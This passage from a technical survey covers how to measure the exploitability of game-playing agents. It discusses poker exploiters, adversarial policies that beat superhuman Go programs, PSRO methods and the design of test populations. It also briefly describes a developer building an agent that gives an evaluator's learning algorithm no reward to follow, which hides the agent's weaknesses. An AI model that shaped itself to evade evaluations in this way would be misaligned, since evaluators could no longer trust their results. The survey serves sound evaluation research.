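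Another of their bots distinguishes every possible hand, but its strategy covers only two bet sizes, the pot and all of a player's chips. If the opponent can use only those bets, a true best response wins 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while local best response loses 536. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response wins 2,403. The bot responds to a bet size outside its strategy as if it were a similar one it covers, which the opponent can exploit. A reference population of programs that all use the same two bets would not reveal this weakness.

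A program's success against local best response is therefore weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 111 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response lost to the agent by 336 thousandths per hand. They interpret this loss as a sign of low exploitability, while noting that it does not prove the agent flawless. But until local best response tried other bets, it lost by even more to the bot with two bet sizes.

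### Exploiters that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that applies only to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network trained to evaluate positions against one particular agent, and combined the network with a search that can look several moves ahead. The exploiter also has access to the agent's strategy and uses it to estimate which hidden cards the agent may hold.

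Tests of the method used games small enough to compute an exact best response. Against the trained agent in Leduc poker, the exploiter won 93% as much as an exact best response, compared with 30% for a near-equilibrium program. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the exploiter won 97% of the maximum, but the near-equilibrium program also won more than 80%. A strong but general opponent can therefore reveal most of an agent's exploitability in one game and miss most of it in another.

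Timbers and colleagues also compared their exploiter with local best response in two-player Texas hold'em, using simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. The figures are in big blinds, added over the two seats:

| Strategy | Exact value | Learned exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Uniformly random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

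Local best response assumes that its opponent always calls, so it does well against a player who does. Exploiting random play takes several moves of planning, which the learned exploiter can do and local best response cannot. Each method misses about a third of the exploitability of a different strategy, but the higher of the two results is always within about 1% of the exact value.

### Exploits of strong Go programs

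The most striking gaps appear in games where the agent is very strong by ordinary standards. Timbers and colleagues used AlphaZero's method to train a Go agent that won every game against the established programs Pachi and GNU Go, even without looking ahead. If the reference population were only those two programs, the agent's restricted exploitability would be the lowest possible.

The learned exploiter nevertheless found a highly effective way to beat the agent no matter how far the agent searched, although the exploit took longer to find when the agent searched more. The exploiter played on until the board was almost full and both sides passed. The agent predicted with high confidence that it had won, but the exploiter won on the final score. Most Go software counts stones as alive unless they have been captured, whereas human players would have agreed to remove the exploiter's dead stones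 and given the agent the win. Whether this weakness matters depends on the scoring rules that apply when the agent is used.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness without this limitation, since human experts have used it to win. They trained adversaries against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs at the time. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

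The adversaries win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, so an evaluator who chose reference opponents for their playing strength would have had no reason to include them. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so it is better evidence of how much testing against strong opponents had missed than of which program is best.

Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and could consistently beat superhuman programs with it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that the central weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained specifically to defend against the attack.

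### When the exploiter fails to learn

The lower bound from a trained exploiter can be much too low. Timbers and colleagues tried their method on a chess agent at different stages of its training. The exploiter succeeded against the agent after 50,000 training steps but failed against every later version they tried, from 100,000 steps onwards. They think the exploiter could not find a first winning line by chance, so it had no reward to learn from.

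At full strength, the chess agent could beat the program Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level. A reference population that included stronger versions of Stockfish would probably have revealed more about the agent than the trained exploiter did.

This kind of failure can distort comparisons between agents. *NashPG* (2025), for example, calculates exact exploitability in small games, but in large ones it trains a new exploiter from scratch against each checkpoint using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Measured exploitability may then fall because the agent has improved or because the exploiter can no longer find a first weakness to learn from. The researchers also play 1,024 games between their final agent and each rival, which is a useful check on relative strength but does not distinguish between these two causes.

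*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of PSRO methods, notes that better methods for finding best responses give more accurate estimates of regret. Timbers and colleagues suggest giving the exploiter a better start by first training its network on the agent's games against itself. The results for two-player Diplomacy are consistent with this: the exploiter that started from DORA's own networks won more often than the one that did not.

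Training also takes a lot of computation. Each run in chess or Go used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Even in Leduc poker, the learned exploiter took 150 seconds, while calculating an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second. Timbers and colleagues therefore recommend the exact calculation wherever it is feasible.

### Tournament results beside exact exploitability

Li and colleagues report both match results and exploitability for game-playing programs that a language model wrote and revised. They selected the programs by match results and never used exploitability as a goal, so exact exploitability calculations in three small games provided an independent test of whether the two measures agree.

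The programs' search procedure did well on both measures. One version ranked first in all four groups of tournament games, which totaled more than 400 games. In Leduc poker, the evolved procedure was less exploitable with 100 simulations per decision than a standard search method with 1,000.

Adding another component, which guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice, raised the programs' average exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc poker and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice. Uniformly random play in Leduc poker has an exploitability of 2.37. The component bases its guesses on the opponent's earlier actions, and Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can choose deceptive actions to mislead it. The opponents used to select the programs evidently did not exploit this weakness enough for selection to remove it.

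Rudolph and colleagues measured exact exploitability in more than 7,000 training runs on five large games with hidden information. They found that methods developed for such games did not outperform policy-gradient methods, a simpler and more general kind of reinforcement learning. Many researchers had thought that ordinary self-play failed in these games, and they spent about a decade developing alternatives. Some extended fictitious play or double oracle, while others built on counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly shifts a strategy towards actions that would have done better.

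### Would a real opponent find the exploit?

A common reply is that a weakness matters little if no realistic opponent would find it. Johanson and colleagues make this point about their own results. Even the least exploitable program they tested could lose 135 thousandths of a big blind per game, well above the 50 that a strong professional aims to win. But they doubt that an opponent could win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

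The exact calculation and local best response both require knowing how a program would act with every hand it might hold, while an ordinary opponent sees only its actions and some of its cards. Li, Xu and colleagues played four programs against Slumbot, and the best won 111 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had won 4,020 thousandths per hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot. In Diplomacy, human experts also gained only a fifth as much from the blueprint agent as trained exploiters did.

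The reply is strongest when the agent will face a stable, known set of opponents. The evaluator can then test the agent against those opponents directly, and those results matter more than the worst case. PULPO won an event of this kind despite an exploitability of 399.

If a few opponents might be perfect exploiters, the evaluator can estimate how common they would have to be to change the decision. Suppose Rockhopper earns 3 thousandths of a big blind per game more than Hyperborean.IRO against ordinary opponents but loses 165 thousandths more against a perfect exploiter. Rockhopper is then the better choice only if it faces perfect exploiters in less than about 1.8% of its games.

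That share can change quickly once opponents can study the agent. Anyone who can download a program can train an exploiter against it for as long as they like, and a single discovery can spread to many players. The attack on KataGo, for example, took machine learning to find, but human experts could then use it unaided.

Keeping the agent's strategy secret removes the direct access that these exploiters need, but may not be enough to protect the agent. The Go attack also beat programs that the adversaries had never trained against, so an attacker who can study one program may be able to beat a private one.

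## Building populations that contain strong exploiters

A reference population can reveal a weakness only if one of its members can exploit it. Evaluators can train new opponents to do this instead of relying on ones they collect. The standard method is a loop that solves the game among the current members, trains a new strategy to beat the solution and adds that strategy to the population. Researchers designed the loop to produce strong agents, but it also produces a list of exploiters.

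### The double oracle algorithm

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003. An oracle, in this context, is a procedure that returns a best response to a given mixture of opponents, and the algorithm uses one for each player. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a single population can serve both players, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table for the current population and find its equilibrium mixture, σ.
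2. Compute a best response to σ from all the strategies in the game.
3. If the response earns more than 0, add it to the population and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop and return σ.

McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use a game with three strategies to show that the result can get worse before it gets better. The row player's payoffs are:

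| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **b2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **b3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the population starts with b1 alone, the algorithm goes through the loop three times:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium | Its restricted exploitability | Its true exploitability | Population exploitability | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 | b1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | b2 |
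| 2 | b1, b2 | b2 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | b3 |
| 3 | b1, b2, b3 | b3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Restricted exploitability is 0 in every round, as it would be in any other symmetric zero-sum game, because no member of a population can gain against that population's own equilibrium. True exploitability rises from 1 to 2 before falling to 0. The population itself improves in the second round, since playing b1 two-thirds of the time and b2 one-third of the time would lose only 2/3. In a ten-strategy version of the game, McAleer and colleagues found that the equilibrium became more exploitable in every round except the last.

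With exact best responses, the algorithm always finds an equilibrium of a finite game. No current member of the population earns more than 0 against σ, so any response that does must be new. Each round therefore adds a new strategy until no strategy in the game earns more than 0 against σ. Because the game is finite, the loop must eventually stop, and σ then has an exploitability of 0.

This can take as many rounds as there are strategies. Starting from rock in rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm has to add both paper and scissors before it can form the uniform mixture. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* cites a proof by Zhang and Sandholm that, under certain assumptions about ties, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of a multi-stage game.

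### Approximate oracles and the stopping test

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapts the algorithm to games too large for exact calculation. It estimates payoffs by simulating matches and finds responses by reinforcement learning, search or evolution. It lets each new strategy train against any mixture of the population. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes double oracle, fictitious play and self-play, which trains only against the newest member, special cases of PSRO.

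The stopping test is less reliable with an approximate oracle, because a learner may miss a profitable response that an exact oracle would find. Against the agent with the secret sequence, for example, a learner would almost certainly find nothing, and PSRO would stop with a highly exploitable strategy. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues call such a result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, meaning that a search with the available computation found no way to exploit it.

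PSRO with the equilibrium mixture still converges in a finite game if the oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable response when one exists. Even a learner that tries random openings meets this condition, because it could eventually hit the secret sequence, but it is unlikely to do so in a realistic amount of training.

### Choosing the mixture to train against

The equilibrium mixture concentrates on the population's strongest members and may give the rest no weight. A new strategy can therefore beat that mixture but perform poorly against other strategies. The uniform mixture includes every member, even the weak ones, and needs fewer simulations because it requires no payoff table. Projected replicator dynamics is a compromise because it always gives every member some weight.

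None of these rules uses payoffs from outside the population. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy. Each time the rule picks a mixture, they add a strategy to the game that is the best response to that mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats all the earlier strategies. The last strategy they construct beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium by itself, but the loop adds it last. In a game with 100 strategies, this takes 99 additions, while a rule that used the payoffs of the whole game could reach the equilibrium in three.

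McAleer and colleagues bring in outside information by training against the least exploitable mixture the population can form. In the second round of the example above, this mixture is two-thirds b1 and one-third b2. Both b2 and b3 earn 2/3 against it, and the algorithm adds b3 because it is new. McAleer and colleagues call the method anytime double oracle because the exploitability of its output never rises, so a user can stop it at any time without getting a worse result than before. Finding the mixture requires an unrestricted opponent. In larger games, anytime PSRO approximates the mixture by adjusting it while a learner trains to exploit it.

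Wang and colleagues observe that population exploitability never rises under any rule for adding strategies, so anytime PSRO's smooth progress is not evidence that it adds better ones. It may instead make better use of the strategies it has when it stops early. In one of McAleer and colleagues' own tests, a version of ordinary PSRO that kept the least exploitable equilibrium it had found so far did only slightly worse than anytime PSRO, which supports this view.

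### Growing a population after it contains an equilibrium

Responding to the population's equilibrium stops being useful once the population contains an equilibrium of the whole game. In the disc game, the inner trio from the earlier example already contains one, because no response can beat its even mixture. Yet the outer trio would win more against weak opponents.

The rectified Nash response of Balduzzi and colleagues can continue past this point because each agent trains only against opponents it already beats or ties. In the inner trio, rock's training therefore leaves out its losses to paper and rewards larger wins against scissors. Moving to the outer circle raises rock's winnings from 1/4 to 1/2, so the new version is an improvement worth adding. Paper and scissors can move outward in the same way.

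Balduzzi and colleagues measure this kind of growth with what they call effective diversity. They add up the wins in the payoff table, weighting each by the equilibrium probabilities of the two agents, and leave out the losses, so losing in new ways does not raise the total. The total is 1/12 for the inner trio and 1/3 for the outer one. If a single agent beats all the others, the equilibrium contains only that agent and effective diversity is 0.

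This is a sensible way to produce specialists, which can make good exploiters. But an agent that ignores its losses isn't trained to fix its weaknesses, and Yao and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. It did best in Balduzzi and colleagues' Blotto and Lotto experiments, but later results were mixed. On random payoff tables, McAleer and colleagues found that it did better than double oracle but worse than its anytime version. In Yao and colleagues' tests on eight-card Goofspiel, its final agents lost to those of all three competing methods, winning 36% to 41% of the time.

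### Rewarding strategies that behave differently

Yao and colleagues' own method, policy space diversity PSRO (PSD-PSRO), gives a new strategy a bonus for behaving differently from every mixture of the existing ones. The training objective is

payoff against the equilibrium mixture + λ × distance to the nearest mixture of the population,

where λ sets the size of the bonus. To measure distance, the method compares the probabilities that two strategies give to each action, averaged over the situations that arise in play. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be expensive, so it samples some mixtures and uses the nearest of those.

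Comparing actions instead of results avoids the problem in the super-scissors example, where a valuable new strategy had the same results as ordinary scissors against every known opponent. Yao and colleagues prove that once the method can no longer enlarge the population's set of mixtures, the population contains an equilibrium. But the bonus also rewards useless differences, such as folding the best hands in poker, so λ has to be small enough for the payoff to matter. The best λ varied between games.

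In eight-card Goofspiel, PSD-PSRO's final agents won 58% of the time against ordinary PSRO, 63% against a version that trains several responses in parallel, and 64% against rectified Nash response. These win rates come from matches between the methods' own agents, so they do not measure how any of them would do against an outside exploiter. Yao and colleagues could measure exploitability in Leduc poker, and PSD-PSRO's was the lowest there too.

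### Adding a strategy close to equilibrium

A best response is usually deterministic, which is a disadvantage if the equilibrium mixes many moves. McAleer and colleagues describe an enlarged rock-paper-scissors game whose equilibrium uses every move equally. With 50 moves, a method that adds one deterministic strategy at a time needs all 50 before it can form the equilibrium, although a single strategy that mixed the moves evenly would be enough.

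Self-Play PSRO is meant to add a rough version of such a strategy in every round. Three processes run at once: an opponent learns to exploit the population's current mixture, a new strategy learns to beat that opponent, and the mixture shifts towards whichever strategies, including the new one, do best against the opponent. The new strategy keeps changing as the opponent adapts, so its average over the round is usually a mixture of several responses. The method adds this average to the population, along with an ordinary best response.

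McAleer and colleagues tested it in Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship and four-round rock-paper-scissors, with about 800,000 practice games per round. From the first round, it was much less exploitable than PSRO or anytime PSRO. The lead did not always last, because the method tended to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO. They suggest switching to anytime PSRO later in training but have no principled way to decide when.

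### Choosing among several candidates

Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' method for picking new agents by estimated population exploitability, trains one candidate against the equilibrium mixture and the others against random mixtures. Random mixtures can work because the same strategy is often the best response to a wide range of mixtures. In the second round of the small example, b3 is the best response to any mixture that plays b1 less than two-thirds of the time, so training against a randomly chosen mixture leads to b3 two times in three.

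The method adds both the chosen candidate and the opponent it trained to exploit the enlarged population while making the estimate. Zhang and colleagues analyze a family of games designed to defeat rules that ignore outside payoffs. Assuming exact best responses, they prove that if a single strategy is an equilibrium, the expected number of additions approaches at most four as the number of candidates grows.

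In their 13-card Goofspiel test, every method had the same amount of play. The table gives average results over four runs for some of them:

| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| PSD-PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.149 |
| PSRO, α-Rank mixture | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.193 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.211 |
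| PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 |

The methods in the middle of the table have results too close to rank with confidence. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.061 for anytime PSRO, which is larger than the gap between its result and that of any of the five nearest methods. The diversity bonus helped with the uniform mixture but not with the equilibrium mixture.

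Global PSRO also did best in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but responding to the equilibrium was slightly better in Kuhn poker, where a small population soon covers most of the game. Most of the gain came from comparing candidates. Performance fell the most when the researchers selected a candidate at random or trained only the response to the equilibrium. Replacing the estimates with exact values improved performance only modestly, which suggests that the estimates were accurate enough for choosing between candidates.

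### Judging methods by the same solver

In this literature, a solver is the rule that picks a mixture from a population. Researchers use a solver to decide what the next strategy should train against, and often use the same solver to choose the mixture whose exploitability they report. If two methods use different solvers, this can make one of two identical populations look better than the other, as an earlier example showed. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a consistency criterion, under which a comparison should apply the same solver to every population, whichever solvers the methods used in training.

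Breaking the criterion can make a method look better or worse than it is. In a random game with 100 strategies, fictitious play appeared to lead double oracle for the first 30 rounds when each used its own solver, but Wang and colleagues found that this lead was not real. In Kuhn poker, the uniform mixture made fictitious play look stuck far from equilibrium even after 100 rounds. The equilibrium mixtures of the same populations improved much faster, so fictitious play had found the necessary strategies.

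The choice of a common solver still matters. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than double oracle when each method used its own solver, but there was little difference when both used the equilibrium. When both used projected replicator dynamics as the solver, which picked less exploitable mixtures from both populations, the method that also trained with it had a modest lead late in training. Wang and colleagues recommend the available solver with the lowest regret, since this comes closest to measuring the best each population can do.

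They found inconsistent comparisons in several published studies, including one from their own group, and in OpenSpiel's code. Yao et al. and Zhang et al. avoid the problem by reporting population exploitability, which does not depend on the training solver.

### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, is the best-known system to train exploiters as a separate class of agent. DeepMind maintained a "league" of current and past agents. The main agents were meant to become strong players. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds of exploiter, which encouraged them to find new specialised attacks.

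McAleer and colleagues describe the procedure as somewhat similar to PSRO, with elements of self-play. An exploiter in the league could be useful even if it was easy to beat, because its purpose was to expose a weakness that the main agents could then train to remove. The exploiters would be a weak final test of the main agents, which had already practised against them.

### How large a population needs to be

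The number of opponents an agent needs may depend on its skill. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. In Wang and colleagues' summary, strategies in a higher layer beat those in a lower one, and strategies within a layer beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle, where players are good enough to have many distinct styles but are still predictable. It narrows towards the bottom, where everyone plays badly, and towards the upper end, where the best strategies have few weaknesses left.

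To see why width matters, suppose one layer contains versions of rock, paper and scissors, but the training population includes only rock. An agent can beat that population by learning to play paper, without rising to a higher layer. If the population includes all three, only an agent from a higher layer can beat every member. A population therefore needs many members to guide training through the middle layers and fewer near the top.

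The account describes typical games, so an evaluator should be careful about using it to justify a short list of strong opponents. A list of the strongest Go programs, for example, would have left out the adversaries that beat KataGo.

### Language models that write strategies as code

Hennes and colleagues generated their rock-paper-scissors programs with a version of PSRO in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaces the reinforcement learner. In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the programs in the current equilibrium. It then tries to write a program that beats them. In the simplest version, its first attempt joins the population. Another version gives the model the program's score and lets it try again, up to ten times, if the program is losing. A third uses AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language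 model edits many programs in parallel and builds on the better ones.

The 43 rock-paper-scissors bots took no part in this training, so they could serve as an outside test. The more powerful search did not produce the best all-round player:

| How the method found each response | Average payoff against the bots | Most that any bot won |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Up to ten retries, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
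| Up to ten retries, with descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| Single attempt, with descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs gradually drop out of the equilibrium, so an effective search stops learning to exploit them. AlphaEvolve's advantage in exploitability is uncertain, since its figure varied by about 20 points across five runs. The gap between the language model and reinforcement learning is much too large to be due to chance. Part of that gap may come from the model's prior knowledge. The bots and the ideas behind them have been public for many years, so even opponents not used in training may not have been entirely new to the model.

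*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a method by Willis and colleagues that converts a language model's strategies into code for repeated social dilemmas. Programs are practical in a reference population because an evaluator can read them to see what each one does and whether two are nearly the same. An evaluator could also show the model the code of the agent under test and ask it for an exploiter. If that agent were the one with the secret sequence, the model could find the opening in the code instead of guessing it.

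### Why a training population makes a poor test

A population with a population exploitability of 0 can still be useless as a list of test opponents. This happens in rock-paper-scissors when the only member plays uniformly at random, because every agent then has a restricted exploitability of 0, even one that always plays rock. Testing against the three pure moves would measure any agent's exploitability in a single round exactly, although each of those moves is itself as exploitable as possible. A test population therefore needs specialists that exploit particular weaknesses. The near-equilibrium strategies that Self-Play PSRO adds to its population may be the best players in it but the least useful exploiters.

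Testing an agent on its own training population is even worse. In the double oracle example, the equilibrium's measured exploitability was 0 in every round, including the one in which its true exploitability was 2. Imperfect training would hide less of the exploitability, but the estimate would still be biased low, because training removes the weaknesses that the population exploits and leaves the others.

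Holding out some of the opponents is the simplest protection. The evaluator should divide them by origin, keeping all the agents from one training run, programmer or method on the same side. If 100 checkpoints come from a single run and the evaluator holds out a random 20, most of those 20 will have near-copies among the other 80, so the test will measure little more than performance on the training set.

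The held-out opponents may still include none that can exploit the finished agent. The evaluator can look for one by freezing the agent and training exploiters against it, preferably with different methods and by people who did not build the agent. The exploiters that PSRO produced during training cannot fully replace these new ones, because each trained against an earlier mixture, but they can be useful starting points, as DORA's networks were in two-player Diplomacy.

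A report of the results should also state who chose the population and how, and how many versions of the agent the developer tested. A developer who picks the opponents can favour an agent without cheating, for example by including only programs with a similar style. Repeated testing also weakens a held-out population, even if no agent trains on it. Suppose every version of an agent has a serious weakness, and the population has a 90% chance of revealing it in each version. A developer who tests one version has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If the developer tests 20 versions and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

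### When the test population becomes familiar

No population stays held out for long. Once an evaluator publishes it, developers can train on it, and they can gradually learn about even a secret population from their scores against it. Replacing the population makes new results hard to compare with old ones.

An agent that loses to an opponent from a published population has a weakness, whatever it trained on, so the population remains useful as a minimum standard. But once developers can train against those opponents, even a perfect score is little evidence of how an agent would perform against unfamiliar ones. For example, training KataGo against the known attack did not remove the central weakness, so testing the defended versions against only the original adversaries could have made them look safer than they were.

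Evaluators can keep scores comparable by saving the old agents and running them against each new population. With 50 saved agents, 43 new opponents and 1,000 matches per pairing, this takes 2.15 million matches, which requires little compute for fast programs but a lot for agents that take minutes to move. Keeping a population secret extends its useful life, but outsiders then cannot check whether its members are any good. One compromise is to publish each population when its replacement is ready.

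Exploiters trained against each new agent stay useful longer than fixed ones, because their strategies do not exist until the agent is finished. However, a developer who knows that evaluators will use a particular learning algorithm can still build an agent that gives the algorithm no reward to follow, as the secret sequence does, without making the agent any less exploitable. Balduzzi and colleagues called the generation of useful opponents an under-studied problem in 2019, and most of the methods that followed judge a new opponent by how much it improves the training population. Few select opponents for how well they expose weaknesses in agents not yet built.
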